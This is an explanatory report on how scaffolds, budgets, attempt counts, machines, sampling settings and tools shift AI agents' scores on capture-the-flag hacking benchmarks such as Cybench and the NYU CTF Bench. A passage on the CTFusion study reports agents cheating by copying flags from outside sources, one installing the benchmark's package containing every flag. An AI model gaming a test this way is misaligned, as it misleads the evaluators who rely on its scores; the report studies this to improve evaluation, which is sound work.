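| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 27.5% | 49.1% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 27.1% |
| Web search | 20.0% | 20.0% | 49.9% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 42.1% |

Each task is worth 2.5 points, so in unguided runs Claude solved only one more task with the pseudoterminal or with web search, which could easily be luck. In guided runs, the pseudoterminal raised its total from 7 tasks to 11, and the newly solved tasks included one that took the first human team just over two hours.

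Without guidance, GPT-4o solved seven tasks, but it solved one fewer with web search and three fewer with the pseudoterminal. It did worse with the pseudoterminal because a command runs there only if the model ends it with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter, and GPT-4o often left this out. In one attempt, it took eight more rounds, over half of its allowance, to get this right, and then it made the same mistake again. Claude formatted its commands correctly throughout.

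The choice of scaffold therefore changes how the two models compare. With the standard scaffold they tied, but with the pseudoterminal, Claude solved twice as many tasks. A tester who used only one scaffold could not have known this.

Models that solved the same share of whole tasks scored differently on the intermediate steps, or subtasks. In the main, single-attempt test, Llama 3.1 405B, Mixtral 8x22B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved 7.5% of the whole tasks, but they scored 20.5%, 15.2% and 11.7% on the subtasks. O1-preview solved fewer whole tasks than GPT-4o but had the highest subtask score of all eight models, 46.8% against GPT-4o's 28.7%.

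That last gap comes mostly from how often the models answered. O1-preview submitted an answer to 78% of the subtasks and GPT-4o to 49%. When they answered, they were right about equally often (60% and 58%). GPT-4o presumably ran out of its five rounds on many of the subtasks it didn't answer, so a higher limit might have closed much of the gap.

A scaffold can also raise the subtask score without helping the agent solve more whole tasks. When Zhang and colleagues removed the notes, GPT-4o's subtask score rose by about four points, but it solved two fewer whole tasks. In three action-only attempts at one task, the agent found a fragment of the flag and submitted it as if it were complete. With the notes, it recognised that the fragment was incomplete and found the rest.

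### The same tasks with more room

In December 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute (US AISI) ran Cybench in a joint pre-release test of o1 with UK AISI, which used a different set of 47 tasks. The conditions were much looser than the original ones (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each agent had ten attempts per task and 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each message. Its prompt included a record of every earlier step instead of only the last three. It also had a Python tool that kept its state between calls and a program for analysing binary files. US AISI also fixed bugs in some of the tasks.

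Three models from the original test were tested again, and all did much better on a single attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 26.2%, GPT-4o from 12.5% to 21%, and o1-preview from 10% to 25.8%. These are all pass@1 scores, so the extra attempts cannot explain the rise. Luck cannot explain it for o1-preview either, because that model solved ten tasks in every one of its ten attempts, compared with four tasks in total in the original test.

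The 11-minute ceiling also disappeared in US AISI's tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview solved, in all ten attempts, two tasks with first solve times of 20 and 32 minutes, and GPT-4o solved both at least some of the time. The ceiling therefore came at least partly from the test rather than the models. US AISI changed the cap, the memory, the tools and some of the tasks together, so its results don't show which change mattered most.

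O1 solved 34.5% of tasks at pass@1 and 45% at pass@10. The public summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives only the 45% and doesn't mention the ten attempts where it describes the result. Comparing this figure with o1-preview's original 10% would greatly overstate OpenAI's progress, because o1-preview solved 35% at pass@10 with US AISI's settings.

The cap also affected this comparison. US AISI tracked how many tasks each model had solved as the number of messages grew, and o1 kept solving more after the other models began to level off. With a lower cap, o1's lead would have been smaller. The tested version of o1 also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, even though the institutes adapted their agents to help it recover, so it might otherwise have scored higher.

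A bigger budget doesn't always bring a better result. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) allowed three attempts per task, each of up to 300 interactions, with a total limit of 245 minutes and 40 US dollars in model fees. Most of the team work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that develops its own hacking models, so they were also ranking their employer's products. They left out seven of Cybench's 40 tasks, including five of its eight web tasks.

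With these settings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 6 of the 33 tasks, or 18%. In US AISI's test, the same version of the model had solved eight of these tasks in all ten attempts with a third of the interactions, so here it failed at least two tasks that it had solved reliably there. The scaffold or the time limit may explain this. Three full attempts within 245 minutes leave only about 16 seconds per interaction, so a slow model could run out of time long before it reached the interaction cap. An expensive model could also use up its budget first.

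*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a later paper from the same company, used only Cybench's 171 subtasks and allowed one attempt and five steps for each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 29.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 43.9% in the original single-attempt test, which also allowed five rounds per subtask, but the much newer model is unlikely to be the weaker hacker.

Mayoral-Vilches found that switching on extended thinking changed the low score by at most one subtask, so too little time to think is probably not the cause. Refusals are a plausible cause, since he reports that general-purpose models increasingly decline even authorised security work. The scaffold may also have contributed. For another model, Kolibri-1, a review of the transcripts attributed a score of 5.3% partly to the software that reads the model's answers.

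The table shows how far the settings differ between runs that all carry the Cybench name.

| Run | What the agent had to solve | Limits | Attempts counted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, main test | 40 tasks | 15 rounds | 1 | 17.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, pseudoterminal | 40 tasks | 15 rounds | Best of 3 | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues, subtasks | Subtasks of the 40 tasks | 5 rounds per subtask | 1 | 43.9% |
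| US AISI and UK AISI | 40 tasks, some repaired | 100 messages | pass@1, from 10 attempts | 26.2% |
| US AISI and UK AISI | 40 tasks, some repaired | 100 messages | pass@10 | 32.5% |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | 33 tasks | 300 interactions per attempt; 245 minutes and $40 per task | Best of 3 | 18% |
| Mayoral-Vilches | 171 subtasks | 5 steps | 1 | Not tested |

The scores of 17.5% and 18% come from different task sets and very different budgets, so their closeness is a coincidence and doesn't confirm either of them.

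### Room at the top

Cybench is close to saturation, the point at which the best models solve nearly every task and their scores no longer show which is better. In the 33-task ranking by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 tasks (82%), their company's own alias2 solved 25 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 24. Gemini 3 Pro solved 21, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16 each, and GPT-5 solved 11.

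The ranking still clearly separates GPT-5 from Opus 4.5. At the top, Opus 4.6 solved three fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.5, a gap small enough to come from chance or the cost cap. Opus 4.5 left only six tasks unsolved, so even a much stronger model could beat it by at most 18 points. Reporting pass@1 or lowering the cost cap could widen the gaps between the strongest models again, but the benchmark would then measure reliability and speed more than the ability to solve hard tasks.

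The benchmark remains difficult for many open models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives pass@10 scores on all 40 tasks: 25% for Code World Model, a model for programming, 17.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, 25% for Qwen3-Coder and 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Opus 4.5 scored 82% in three attempts, so these low scores may reflect the limitations of the four models tested, but not "the current limitations of frontier LLMs", as the report concludes.

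Scoring by subtask also leaves more room for differences between models to show. In Mayoral-Vilches's October 2026 results, the scores range from 5.3% to 56.1%, and even very small models show progress. Further training raised one model with about four billion parameters from 7.6% to 21.1%. But Opus 5.5 scored far below Mistral Large 4 (54.4%) and the company's largest model (56.1%), so a wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee that the ranking reflects hacking ability.

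### Published solutions and live competitions

A model may also score high on an old public benchmark by recalling solutions from its training data instead of working them out, a problem known as contamination. Zhang and colleagues chose recent competitions to reduce this risk. In their tests, nearly all successful runs were on tasks released after the model's training data ended, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the main exception.

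That protection no longer holds. The newest tasks in Cybench date from March 2024, and the benchmark's public files include solution scripts. Training data collected since then may include the tasks and their solutions. The score alone doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 memorised its 27 solutions.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, distinguish contamination, which happens in training, from cheating, in which an agent looks up a solution during the test. They studied both on 180 tasks from the NYU CTF Bench, an older benchmark drawn from student-run competitions at New York University. They first gave web search to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, and told it to begin each task with a search. Its success rate rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of which involved copying the flag from an outside source. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software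 package, which contained every flag.

Turning off web search prevents this kind of cheating but does not remove contamination. To estimate its effect, Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to use no pre-trained knowledge and rely only on its own reasoning. Its pass@3 fell from 14.4% to 9.4% with GPT-4.1, and from 12.8% to 10% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute much of this drop to contamination. The evidence is weak because a model may be unable to ignore what it has memorised. The instruction could also have discouraged the models from using general security knowledge, which any solver needs.

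Their main answer is CTFusion, which enters agents in live competitions, where the organisers have not yet published the tasks or solutions. Separate team accounts for each agent would crowd the scoreboard and distort the human teams' rankings, while a shared account would mark a task as solved for every agent once one had solved it. CTFusion therefore places a relay between the agents and the competition's server, so that the organisers see a single team and each agent sees only its own progress. The relay passes on the first correct flag for each task and checks any later submissions itself.

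Lee and colleagues entered five competitions in July and August 2025. They combined three models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with two agents, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, and allowed three attempts per task at about three dollars each. On average, the six combinations solved 6.3% of the live tasks, compared with 14.4% on the NYU CTF Bench. One of the competitions was SekaiCTF, whose earlier editions supplied 12 of Cybench's tasks. Five of the six combinations were unranked there, apparently because they solved none of its 37 tasks.

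Contamination may explain part of the gap between 6.3% and 14.4%, but the live events may also have been harder. CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight that players use as a rough guide to its difficulty. The live events had an average weight of 39.6, and the older ones 31.6. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they cannot separate the two causes. The three models finished in the same order on both sets, so the older tasks may still rank models correctly even if they exaggerate absolute ability, though three models are too few to rely on this.

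The budget also limited these agents on the NYU CTF Bench, where 45% of failed attempts ended because the agent had spent its three dollars. A higher cap might have raised the scores, and the same is probably true of the live tasks. Live scores therefore still depend on the cap, even though the agents can't have memorised the solutions.

Live competitions are also hard to repeat. Most of these five lasted about two days, which was too short for enough runs to calculate reliable margins of error. Next year's model can't take the same test under the same conditions, because the solutions will be public by then. Lee and colleagues recommend giving priority to live tests and using fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence. This makes sense for checking whether a high score carries over to new tasks. But a fixed benchmark is still better for measuring how a single setting affects the score, because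 testers need to run the same tasks twice and change only that setting.

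## Kali Linux against Ubuntu on the NYU CTF Bench

In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested how the operating system of the agent's machine affects results. On the 200 tasks of the NYU CTF Bench, Kali Linux raised the score by 9.5 percentage points over Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux. That is more than the gap between the two best of their ten models, Claude Opus 4.5 (59%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52%).

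### The benchmark

The tasks come from the 2017 to 2023 editions of New York University's annual competition. For *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) collected 568 tasks and published the 200 they had checked by hand. About half of the 200 are cryptography (52) or reverse engineering (51) tasks, 39 are binary exploitation, and only 19 are web tasks.

In the original test, the agent worked on an Ubuntu machine with compilers, debuggers, Python and a few other tools. The prompt listed the installed tools and told the model it could install more. For reverse engineering and binary exploitation, the scaffold also provided a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues withheld it from other tasks, such as web ones, so that the model wouldn't waste effort trying to decompile a Python script.

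Each model had five attempts at each task, and one success counted as solving it. The category scores for GPT-4, the best model, add up to ten solved tasks, or 5%. Claude 3 solved about eight. Claude 3 beat the median human score in the 2022 finals, by 1,500 points to 1,321, because a single task can be worth up to 500 points. Running out of rounds accounted for 43% of Claude 3's failures and 25% of GPT-4's.

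### D-CIPHER

Merves and colleagues built their agent on D-CIPHER, a scaffold that Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) modelled on human competition teams. It divides the work among several agents. An "auto-prompter" first examines the task and writes the opening prompt. A planner then makes a plan and hands one job at a time to an executor, which runs the commands and returns a summary.

Each executor starts with an empty memory and sees only its own earlier reasoning and its last five commands and outputs. This keeps long outputs away from the planner, which retains its whole conversation. But a new executor may have to examine files that an earlier one had already read, and Udeshi and colleagues traced one failed task to this.

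The auto-prompter can use up to 5 rounds, the planner 30 and each executor 100, and they share a budget of three dollars per task. Since the planner can call a new executor in every round, the round caps alone would allow thousands of rounds, so the budget matters more in practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts most often ended when the budget ran out, while most other models tended to give up first. Few attempts used up the planner's rounds, except with Llama 3.1 405B, which had trouble calling its tools.

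Researchers have kept using the three-dollar limit with newer models. Lee and colleagues used it when they ran D-CIPHER on this benchmark for CTFusion, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) applied it to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Udeshi and colleagues also removed parts of the scaffold to see what each contributed.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original single agent, rerun | 13% | 6% |
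| D-CIPHER without planner | 14% | 9% |
| D-CIPHER, complete | 19% | 10.5% |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 22% | 9.5% |

Claude scored five points higher with the planner. Adding the auto-prompter lowered its score by three points, or six tasks. The whole net loss came from binary exploitation, where Claude solved 11 tasks without the auto-prompter and 5 with it. On one task, the auto-prompter's commands kept failing and it wrote nothing useful. On another, a decoy misled the auto-prompter, and the planner and executors followed the wrong lead. GPT-4o solved two more tasks with the auto-prompter than without it.

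Udeshi and colleagues report in their abstract that D-CIPHER scored 22% on the NYU CTF Bench and 22.5% on Cybench. The first score comes from the version without the auto-prompter and the second from the version with it. Combining them makes D-CIPHER look a little better than either version was.

### The gain from Kali

Merves and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a custom Kali machine with over 100 penetration-testing tools preinstalled, and added agents that look for suitable tools during the attempt. They used a factorial design, which varies several settings in combination instead of one at a time. With two machines, and automatic prompting and category-specific tips each on or off, a full design would have eight combinations.

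This design can show whether one setting changes the effect of another. Suppose an agent without tips scores 30% on Ubuntu and 43% on Kali, while with tips it scores 34% and 40%. Kali then adds 13 points without tips but only 6 with them. These scores are invented, but the pattern resembles what Merves and colleagues found: automatic prompting and tips often lowered the score on well-equipped machines. If so, how much Kali helps depends on which prompts the tester uses.

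The study's abstract gives the 9.5-point gain but not the model or models, the tasks used, the round or cost cap, the number of attempts or a margin of error. If the comparison covered all 200 tasks, the gain is 19 tasks. How easily chance could produce that gain depends on how many tasks changed result in either direction. If 40 tasks had been solved only in Kali and 21 only in Ubuntu, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. The evidence would be weak if well over 80 tasks had changed result. A gain of this size is therefore probably real if the comparison used the whole benchmark, and much less certain if it used a small part of it.

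Memorised solutions are less of a problem here than in a comparison between models, because the same model has memorised the same solutions whichever machine it uses. They matter more for interpreting Claude Opus 4.5's score of 59%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 22% with the original D-CIPHER, and the 37-point rise reflects a newer model, a better-equipped machine and perhaps more exposure to published solutions. If Kali had also raised the older model's score by 9.5 points, most of the rise would still have to come from the change of model.

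Merves and colleagues also found no meaningful benefit from using models of different strength as planner and executor. This agrees with the earlier tests, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 19% to 13% when the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced it as executor. Gemini 3 Flash cost the least per solved task, at $0.05. Udeshi and colleagues averaged costs over solved tasks only. If Merves and colleagues did the same, the true cost of obtaining a flag is higher, because failed attempts also cost money.

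### Why installed tools might help

Agents for CTF tasks often run on Kali because of its preinstalled tools, according to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025). It's not obvious why having the tools preinstalled would raise an agent's score, since an agent on Ubuntu can usually install the same ones if it has an internet connection.

Kali may help by sparing the agent from installing tools, which can take several rounds if something goes wrong. An installation can also produce a long log, which D-CIPHER cuts off at 25,000 characters but may send to the executor's model several times before it drops out of memory. An agent limited to 15 or 30 rounds would lose a serious share of them to a few installations. Rounds rarely run out in D-CIPHER, so Kali would mainly save money there, which should help a model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than one that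 gives up early.

Installed tools may also act as hints about what to try. An agent that finds a specialised program may use it instead of writing its own script. This would fit the finding about tips, which D-CIPHER uses partly to recommend tools. On Kali, such advice may add little and steer the agent away from a better approach. But the tips could also hurt because they are bad advice for some tasks, so the result doesn't establish that the tools act as hints.

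An agent on Ubuntu may be unable to install some tools, either because it has no internet connection or because it can't get the installation to work. The original D-CIPHER machine had a connection, but Udeshi and colleagues describe an attempt in which a debugging script kept failing because supporting programs were missing, and the agent never fixed the problem. That attempt might have succeeded on a machine with the debugger already installed and tested.

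Better web tools probably don't explain the whole gain. The benchmark has only 19 web tasks, so if the gain was 19 tasks, web tools could explain all of it only if every web task went from failure on Ubuntu to success on Kali.

These results do not show that Kali itself is better than Ubuntu, because the operating system and the tools changed together. The two are easy to separate. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated networks, runs its attacking machine on Ubuntu with common scanning, web and password tools, and the agent can install others. If Merves and colleagues' agents did as well on Ubuntu with the same 100 tools as they did on Kali, the operating system would not matter.

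The comparison in the abstract shows the combined effect but does not separate these explanations. A tester could separate them by counting the rounds and money that agents on Ubuntu spend on installation, or by cutting off the internet on both machines. Keeping the tools installed but removing the list of tools from the prompt would show how much the list matters. The government institutes' joint exercise took the opposite approach, removing tools from a scaffold.

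A simpler precaution is to check which tools each agent has. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares the costs of four agents that look for vulnerabilities. Its researchers listed the programs on each agent's machine and confirmed that all four had the same main analysis tools, so a missing debugger could not explain differences between the agents.

### Tuning the model's settings

The tester also chooses the settings the model uses to generate text. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) varied temperature, top-p and the maximum number of tokens in D-CIPHER. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. Top-p limits which words it can pick. At 0.9, the model chooses only from the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability, and at 1.0 it chooses from all words.

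The agent had one attempt at each of the 50 tasks in CTFTiny, a subset of the NYU CTF Bench. The table shows how many it solved. Each row changes one setting and leaves the others at their defaults.

| Setting | Values tried | Default | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1.0 | 1.0 | Best at 1.0, with 38 | Best at 0.6, with 21 |
| Top-p | 0.25 to 1.0 | 1.0 | 38 at 1.0; about 32 to 34 from 0.25 to 0.85 | Best at 0.9, with 21 |
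| Maximum tokens | 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 | 4,096 | 38 at 4,096; fewer at the other two | 20 at 4,096; 10 at 8,192 |

No change to the default settings improved Claude's score, and reducing top-p lowered its score by four to six tasks, or 8 to 12 percentage points. Tuning temperature or top-p raised GPT-4.1's default score of 20 by only one task, which could easily be luck. Shao, Rani and colleagues conclude that a high temperature and top-p help strong models because they encourage exploration. Udeshi and colleagues had earlier found a small effect in the same direction with GPT-4o, which solved 10.5% of the full benchmark at temperature 1.0 and 9% at 0.95, a difference of three tasks.

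Claude's three peak scores all occur at the default settings, so they probably come from the same run. If so, one lucky run would appear as the best result in every row. An agent that solves 33 tasks on average would solve 38 or more at most about 9% of the time. However, Claude's scores barely changed between the lower top-p values, which suggests that luck plays a smaller part. Repeating the default run a few times would be an easy way to settle whether luck explains the peaks.

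The fall in GPT-4.1's score at 8,192 tokens is harder to explain, because a higher limit allows the model to write more but doesn't force it to. Shao, Rani and colleagues suggest that longer responses may overwhelm the model's attention or become too wordy. Without repeated runs, a technical fault can't be ruled out either, and the result isn't enough to conclude that testers should keep the limit low. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* set the maximum output at 128,000 tokens for all four of its agents.

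Shao, Rani and colleagues also had a language model classify the reasons for each failure. Gaps in knowledge were the most common, followed by failure to turn a weakness into a working attack and insufficient exploration. Problems with the machine were among the rarest. This is only weak evidence against a large benefit from installed tools, because an agent that never tries to run a missing program produces no error message, and the classifier might well record the failure as a gap in knowledge. CTFTiny also leaves out tasks that earlier agents found prohibitively hard, which may include some that need unusual tools. Because of this selection, Claude Sonnet 4's 76% on CTFTiny can't be compared with Claude Opus 4.5's 59% on the full benchmark.

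### Comparing models and equipping an attacker

Suppose one laboratory tests Claude Opus 4.5 on Ubuntu and another tests Gemini 3 Pro on Kali. If Kali raises both models' scores by 9.5 points, the laboratories would report about 49.5% for Claude and 52% for Gemini, so the weaker model would appear to lead. Testing both models on the same machine removes this error. The ranking could still differ between machines, because a model that is good at finding and installing software has less to gain from Kali. Merves and colleagues add that their scores partly reflect how well each model works with the scaffold's tools and with the software that connects the model to the scaffold.

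Kali is the better choice for estimating what an attacker could do. It is free, so a score on a bare Ubuntu machine understates the ability of anyone who downloads it. The attacker doesn't need to know which of Kali's tools to use if the agent can choose. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that AI as of April 2026 made offensive cyber abilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. Participants in an earlier RAND study had generally struggled even with AI assistance.

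A developer can't correct an Ubuntu score by adding 9.5 points, because that gain was measured with one scaffold on one set of competition tasks. It may be close to zero for a model that already installs the tools it needs. The developer would have to run the model again on Kali, and even that score would be only a lower bound on the model's ability.

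## The government institutes' joint experiment on test settings

In 2025, government testers from the UK, the EU and Australia tried a wider range of settings than Merves and colleagues, who had varied the agent's machine and its prompts. The testers used two models and changed the token limit, the number of attempts, the temperature, the prompt and the tools, one at a time. Few of the changes clearly affected the success rate. But when the testers read the transcripts, they found that faults in the test had contributed to some of the failures.

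The experiment was the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise by a network of government AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of the three members that ran the cyber tests. UK AISI led the work, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The network released its results in July 2025 and a paper in January 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), says the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. That may be why the testers identified the models only as E and F.

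### The baseline

The testers ran two open models on the 40 Cybench tasks and on 79 InterCode tasks, which come from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, lists the baseline settings and the ones the testers varied.

| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million; other limits simulated |
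| Attempts per task | 10 | Other numbers estimated from the same runs |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 and 1.15 |
| Prompt | Standard | Two prompts that asked for more explicit reasoning |
| Tools | Command line and Python | No command-line tools; no Python tool |

With the standard prompt, E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on InterCode and 10.5% on Cybench. F's rates were 56.5% and 8.2%. These rates come from runs at a temperature of 1.0, the testers' baseline for comparing prompts.

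Both models were weak for their time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 26.2% on Cybench in the US and UK institutes' test of December 2024. On a 78-task version of InterCode, Inspect Evals' *InterCode* reports 93.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 89.7% for GPT-5.1, with one attempt per task. Low scores also make a setting's effect harder to measure. F's 8.2% on Cybench is about 33 successes in 400 attempts, and many of them probably came from the same few easy tasks.

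The testers estimated the effect of each setting with HiBayES, UK AISI's statistical software, which accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Among the settings, only temperature had a statistically clear effect, and only for E.

### Reaching a limit and being limited by it

When E failed a Cybench task, it had reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens about 81% of the time, compared with about 19% for F. On InterCode, the figures were about 22% and 4%. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely changed E's success rate on Cybench, even though it had often reached the lower limit. Neither model gained much on InterCode either. The testers had no 5-million-token data for F on Cybench.

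An agent that reaches a limit may not have been getting any closer to the flag. The limit causes the failure only if the agent would have succeeded with a higher one. An agent that repeats the same command forever will always fail, whether the limit is 2.5 million, 5 million or 50 million tokens. E's transcripts show that it often behaved somewhat like this.

Limits on the number of rounds have also caused failures. InterCode originally allowed ten rounds per attempt. Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that their agents often discovered the flag but ran out of rounds before submitting it. They raised the cap to 12 rounds, and later to 30 for their best agent. That agent solved 81 of 85 tasks within five attempts, and 77 when they returned the cap to ten.

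An agent that rarely reached the limit did not necessarily have a large enough budget. F used far fewer tokens than E on failed tasks because it gave up early. With a scaffold that kept it working, F might have benefited from a larger budget, or it might have looped as E did.

To separate these cases, the testers worked out how each model would have scored under other limits. They recorded whether each attempt succeeded and how many tokens it used. For any limit L, the simulated success rate is then

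S(L) = attempts that succeeded using at most L tokens / all attempts

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task. It succeeds after 90,000 tokens in one and after 400,000 in another, gives up after 200,000 in the third and reaches the limit of 2.5 million in the fourth. The simulated success rate is 0% with a limit of 50,000 tokens, 25% with 100,000 and 50% with 500,000. It stays at 50% up to the real limit, so the limit did not cut off a run of late successes. If the rate were still rising at 2.5 million, the tester would have a good reason to raise the limit.

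On InterCode, both models' success rates rose steeply up to about 150,000 tokens, and F passed 50% with 125,000. On Cybench, the success rate had barely reached 5% by 150,000 tokens. Both models had mostly stopped improving by 1 million tokens on either benchmark, so the baseline limit was well past the point where extra tokens helped.

The number of messages in each attempt fits this pattern. In the baseline runs, failed attempts averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. The median success took 17 to 19 messages, depending on the prompt. A limit of 50 messages, the default in Inspect Evals' version of InterCode, would have cut short most of the failed attempts but not the typical success.

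A simulated curve is less reliable near the top of its range. If the testers pooled the attempts they collected from the 2.5-million and 5-million runs for every simulated limit, an attempt that stopped at 2.5 million would count as a failure at 4 million, although it might have succeeded by then. Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts succeed under the smaller limit and 4 of 10 under the larger one. The pooled curve would rise from 20% to only 30%, when the true rise is from 20% to 40%. Comparing the two sets of runs directly avoids this problem, so it is the better evidence that doubling the budget did not help E.

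The result applies only to these two models. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, UK AISI tested stronger models on different tasks, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. UK AISI therefore advises testers to plot success against tokens for a comparable model before the main test, and to set the limit beyond the point where the curve levels off.

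### How many attempts are enough

The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts per task and then levelled off, so the testers concluded that ten attempts were not much better than five. But F solved 45 of the 79 InterCode tasks (57%) in some attempts and failed them in others, and E had similarly mixed results on 39 (49%).

These two findings are compatible because luck on individual tasks largely cancels out in an average. Suppose that each of F's 45 mixed tasks has an even chance of success and that the other 34 always turn out the same way. With one attempt per task, chance would typically move the benchmark score by about 4.2 percentage points. With five attempts the figure would be 1.9 points, and with ten, 1.3. Going from five attempts to ten doubles the number of runs but improves precision by only about half a point. Extra attempts also can't correct for the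 small number of tasks, since a different set of 79 might be easier or harder.

Five attempts work less well for pass@k, because an agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five. With ten attempts, the chance of failing them all falls to 35%.

Because so many tasks are mixed, the score depends heavily on whether it is an average or pass@k. The average gives partial credit for a mixed task, while pass@10 gives full credit. If attempts at the mixed tasks succeeded half the time on average, pass@10 on InterCode would be roughly 85% for F and 92% for E, compared with averages of 56.5% and 67.5%. E's lead would shrink from 11 points to about 7. These estimates are rough because the averages come from runs at a higher temperature.

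The testers suggested that future exercises consider pass@k for cases where one success is enough. Pass@k suits an attacker who can retry freely, but it's a poor way to compare settings. If a new prompt cut the success rate on a task from 60% to 40%, pass@10 would fall only from 99.99% to 99.4%. A tester would probably miss the change in pass@10 but would easily see it in the average success rate.

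*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends reporting an average with a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability. Testers would claim a difference between two models only if their intervals did not overlap, and would add attempts until the intervals were narrow enough. If an agent succeeds once in ten attempts, and all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, the estimate is 17%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 41%. On simulated data and mathematics problems, this method ranked models more stably than pass@k and needed fewer attempts.

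### Temperature and prompts

E did best at temperatures of about 0.85 to 1.0, and F at 0.55. On InterCode, E's average score was about 39% lower at 1.15 than at 0.55, while the number of distinct tool messages, which the testers used to measure the variety of its actions, rose by about 142%. Variety may help an agent that is stuck on a bad idea, but much of it here was probably wasted. F's score changed little with temperature.

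F may have been steadier because of two other settings, top-p and top-k. The testers ran it with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, so it could choose only from the 64 most likely words at each step. E had a top-p of 1 and no top-k limit, so a high temperature could lead it to pick very unlikely words. To find out whether the models themselves differ, a tester would have to run both with the same top-p and top-k.

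UK AISI reverses the temperature result in its summary, reporting that F's accuracy declined and E's was largely unaffected. This is probably a slip, because the decline appears in E in both the statistical analysis and the separate temperature analysis. Either way, testers should try a few settings for each model on a handful of representative tasks before the main test. They should then rerun the chosen setting on other tasks, because the best of five temperatures may have scored highest by luck.

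The testers wrote several alternative prompts, tried them on E and chose two for the full comparison. One asked the model to write out its reasoning. The other asked it to reason step by step and included a worked example.

| Average success rate | Standard prompt | Written reasoning | Step by step, with example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, InterCode | 67.5% | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| F, InterCode | 56.5% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
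| E, Cybench | 10.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| F, Cybench | 8.2% | Not reported | 7.7% |

The standard prompt did best in all seven comparisons, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Each row compares the new prompts with the same baseline runs, so one lucky baseline would make both alternatives look worse. The differences on Cybench are tiny, since 1.5 points is six attempts out of 400. The InterCode differences are larger, at about five points, but F's score with the worked example had a standard deviation of 5.5 points between attempts. The HiBayES analysis showed no significant effect from the prompt. The results give no reason to expect these instructions to help, but they aren't strong evidence of harm either.

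### Removing a tool

The testers removed either the command-line tools or the Python tool from the scaffold. The agent could no longer call the removed tool directly, but the underlying programs stayed on the machine. Success rates fell slightly. E lost most without the command line, while F did about equally well whichever tool was removed. The HiBayES analysis again showed no significant effect.

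Both agents soon found ways around the missing tools. Without the Python tool, they ran Python from the command line, and without the command line, they ran its commands from Python scripts. They also used the text editor more when they had no command line, E about seven times as often as before and F nearly twice as often. Because the programs were still available, the experiment measured only the loss of a convenient way to reach them, so it doesn't contradict the gain that Merves and colleagues found from a machine with more tools installed.

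The workarounds used many more tokens. On InterCode, removing the Python tool added 604 million tokens for E, which the testers describe as a 13-fold increase, and 372 million for F, a 120-fold increase. F's multiple is hard to reconcile with the other token figures. It implies a baseline total of about 3 million tokens, only slightly more than a single attempt uses when it reaches the limit, yet F reached the limit in about 4% of hundreds of attempts. The two calculations must have counted tokens or attempts differently, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

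The testers deliberately made the conditions harder by still telling the agents in the prompt that they had the missing tool. The agents kept trying to call the tool, so some of the extra tokens and failures may come from the false instruction rather than from the tool's absence. A run with a corrected prompt would separate the two effects.

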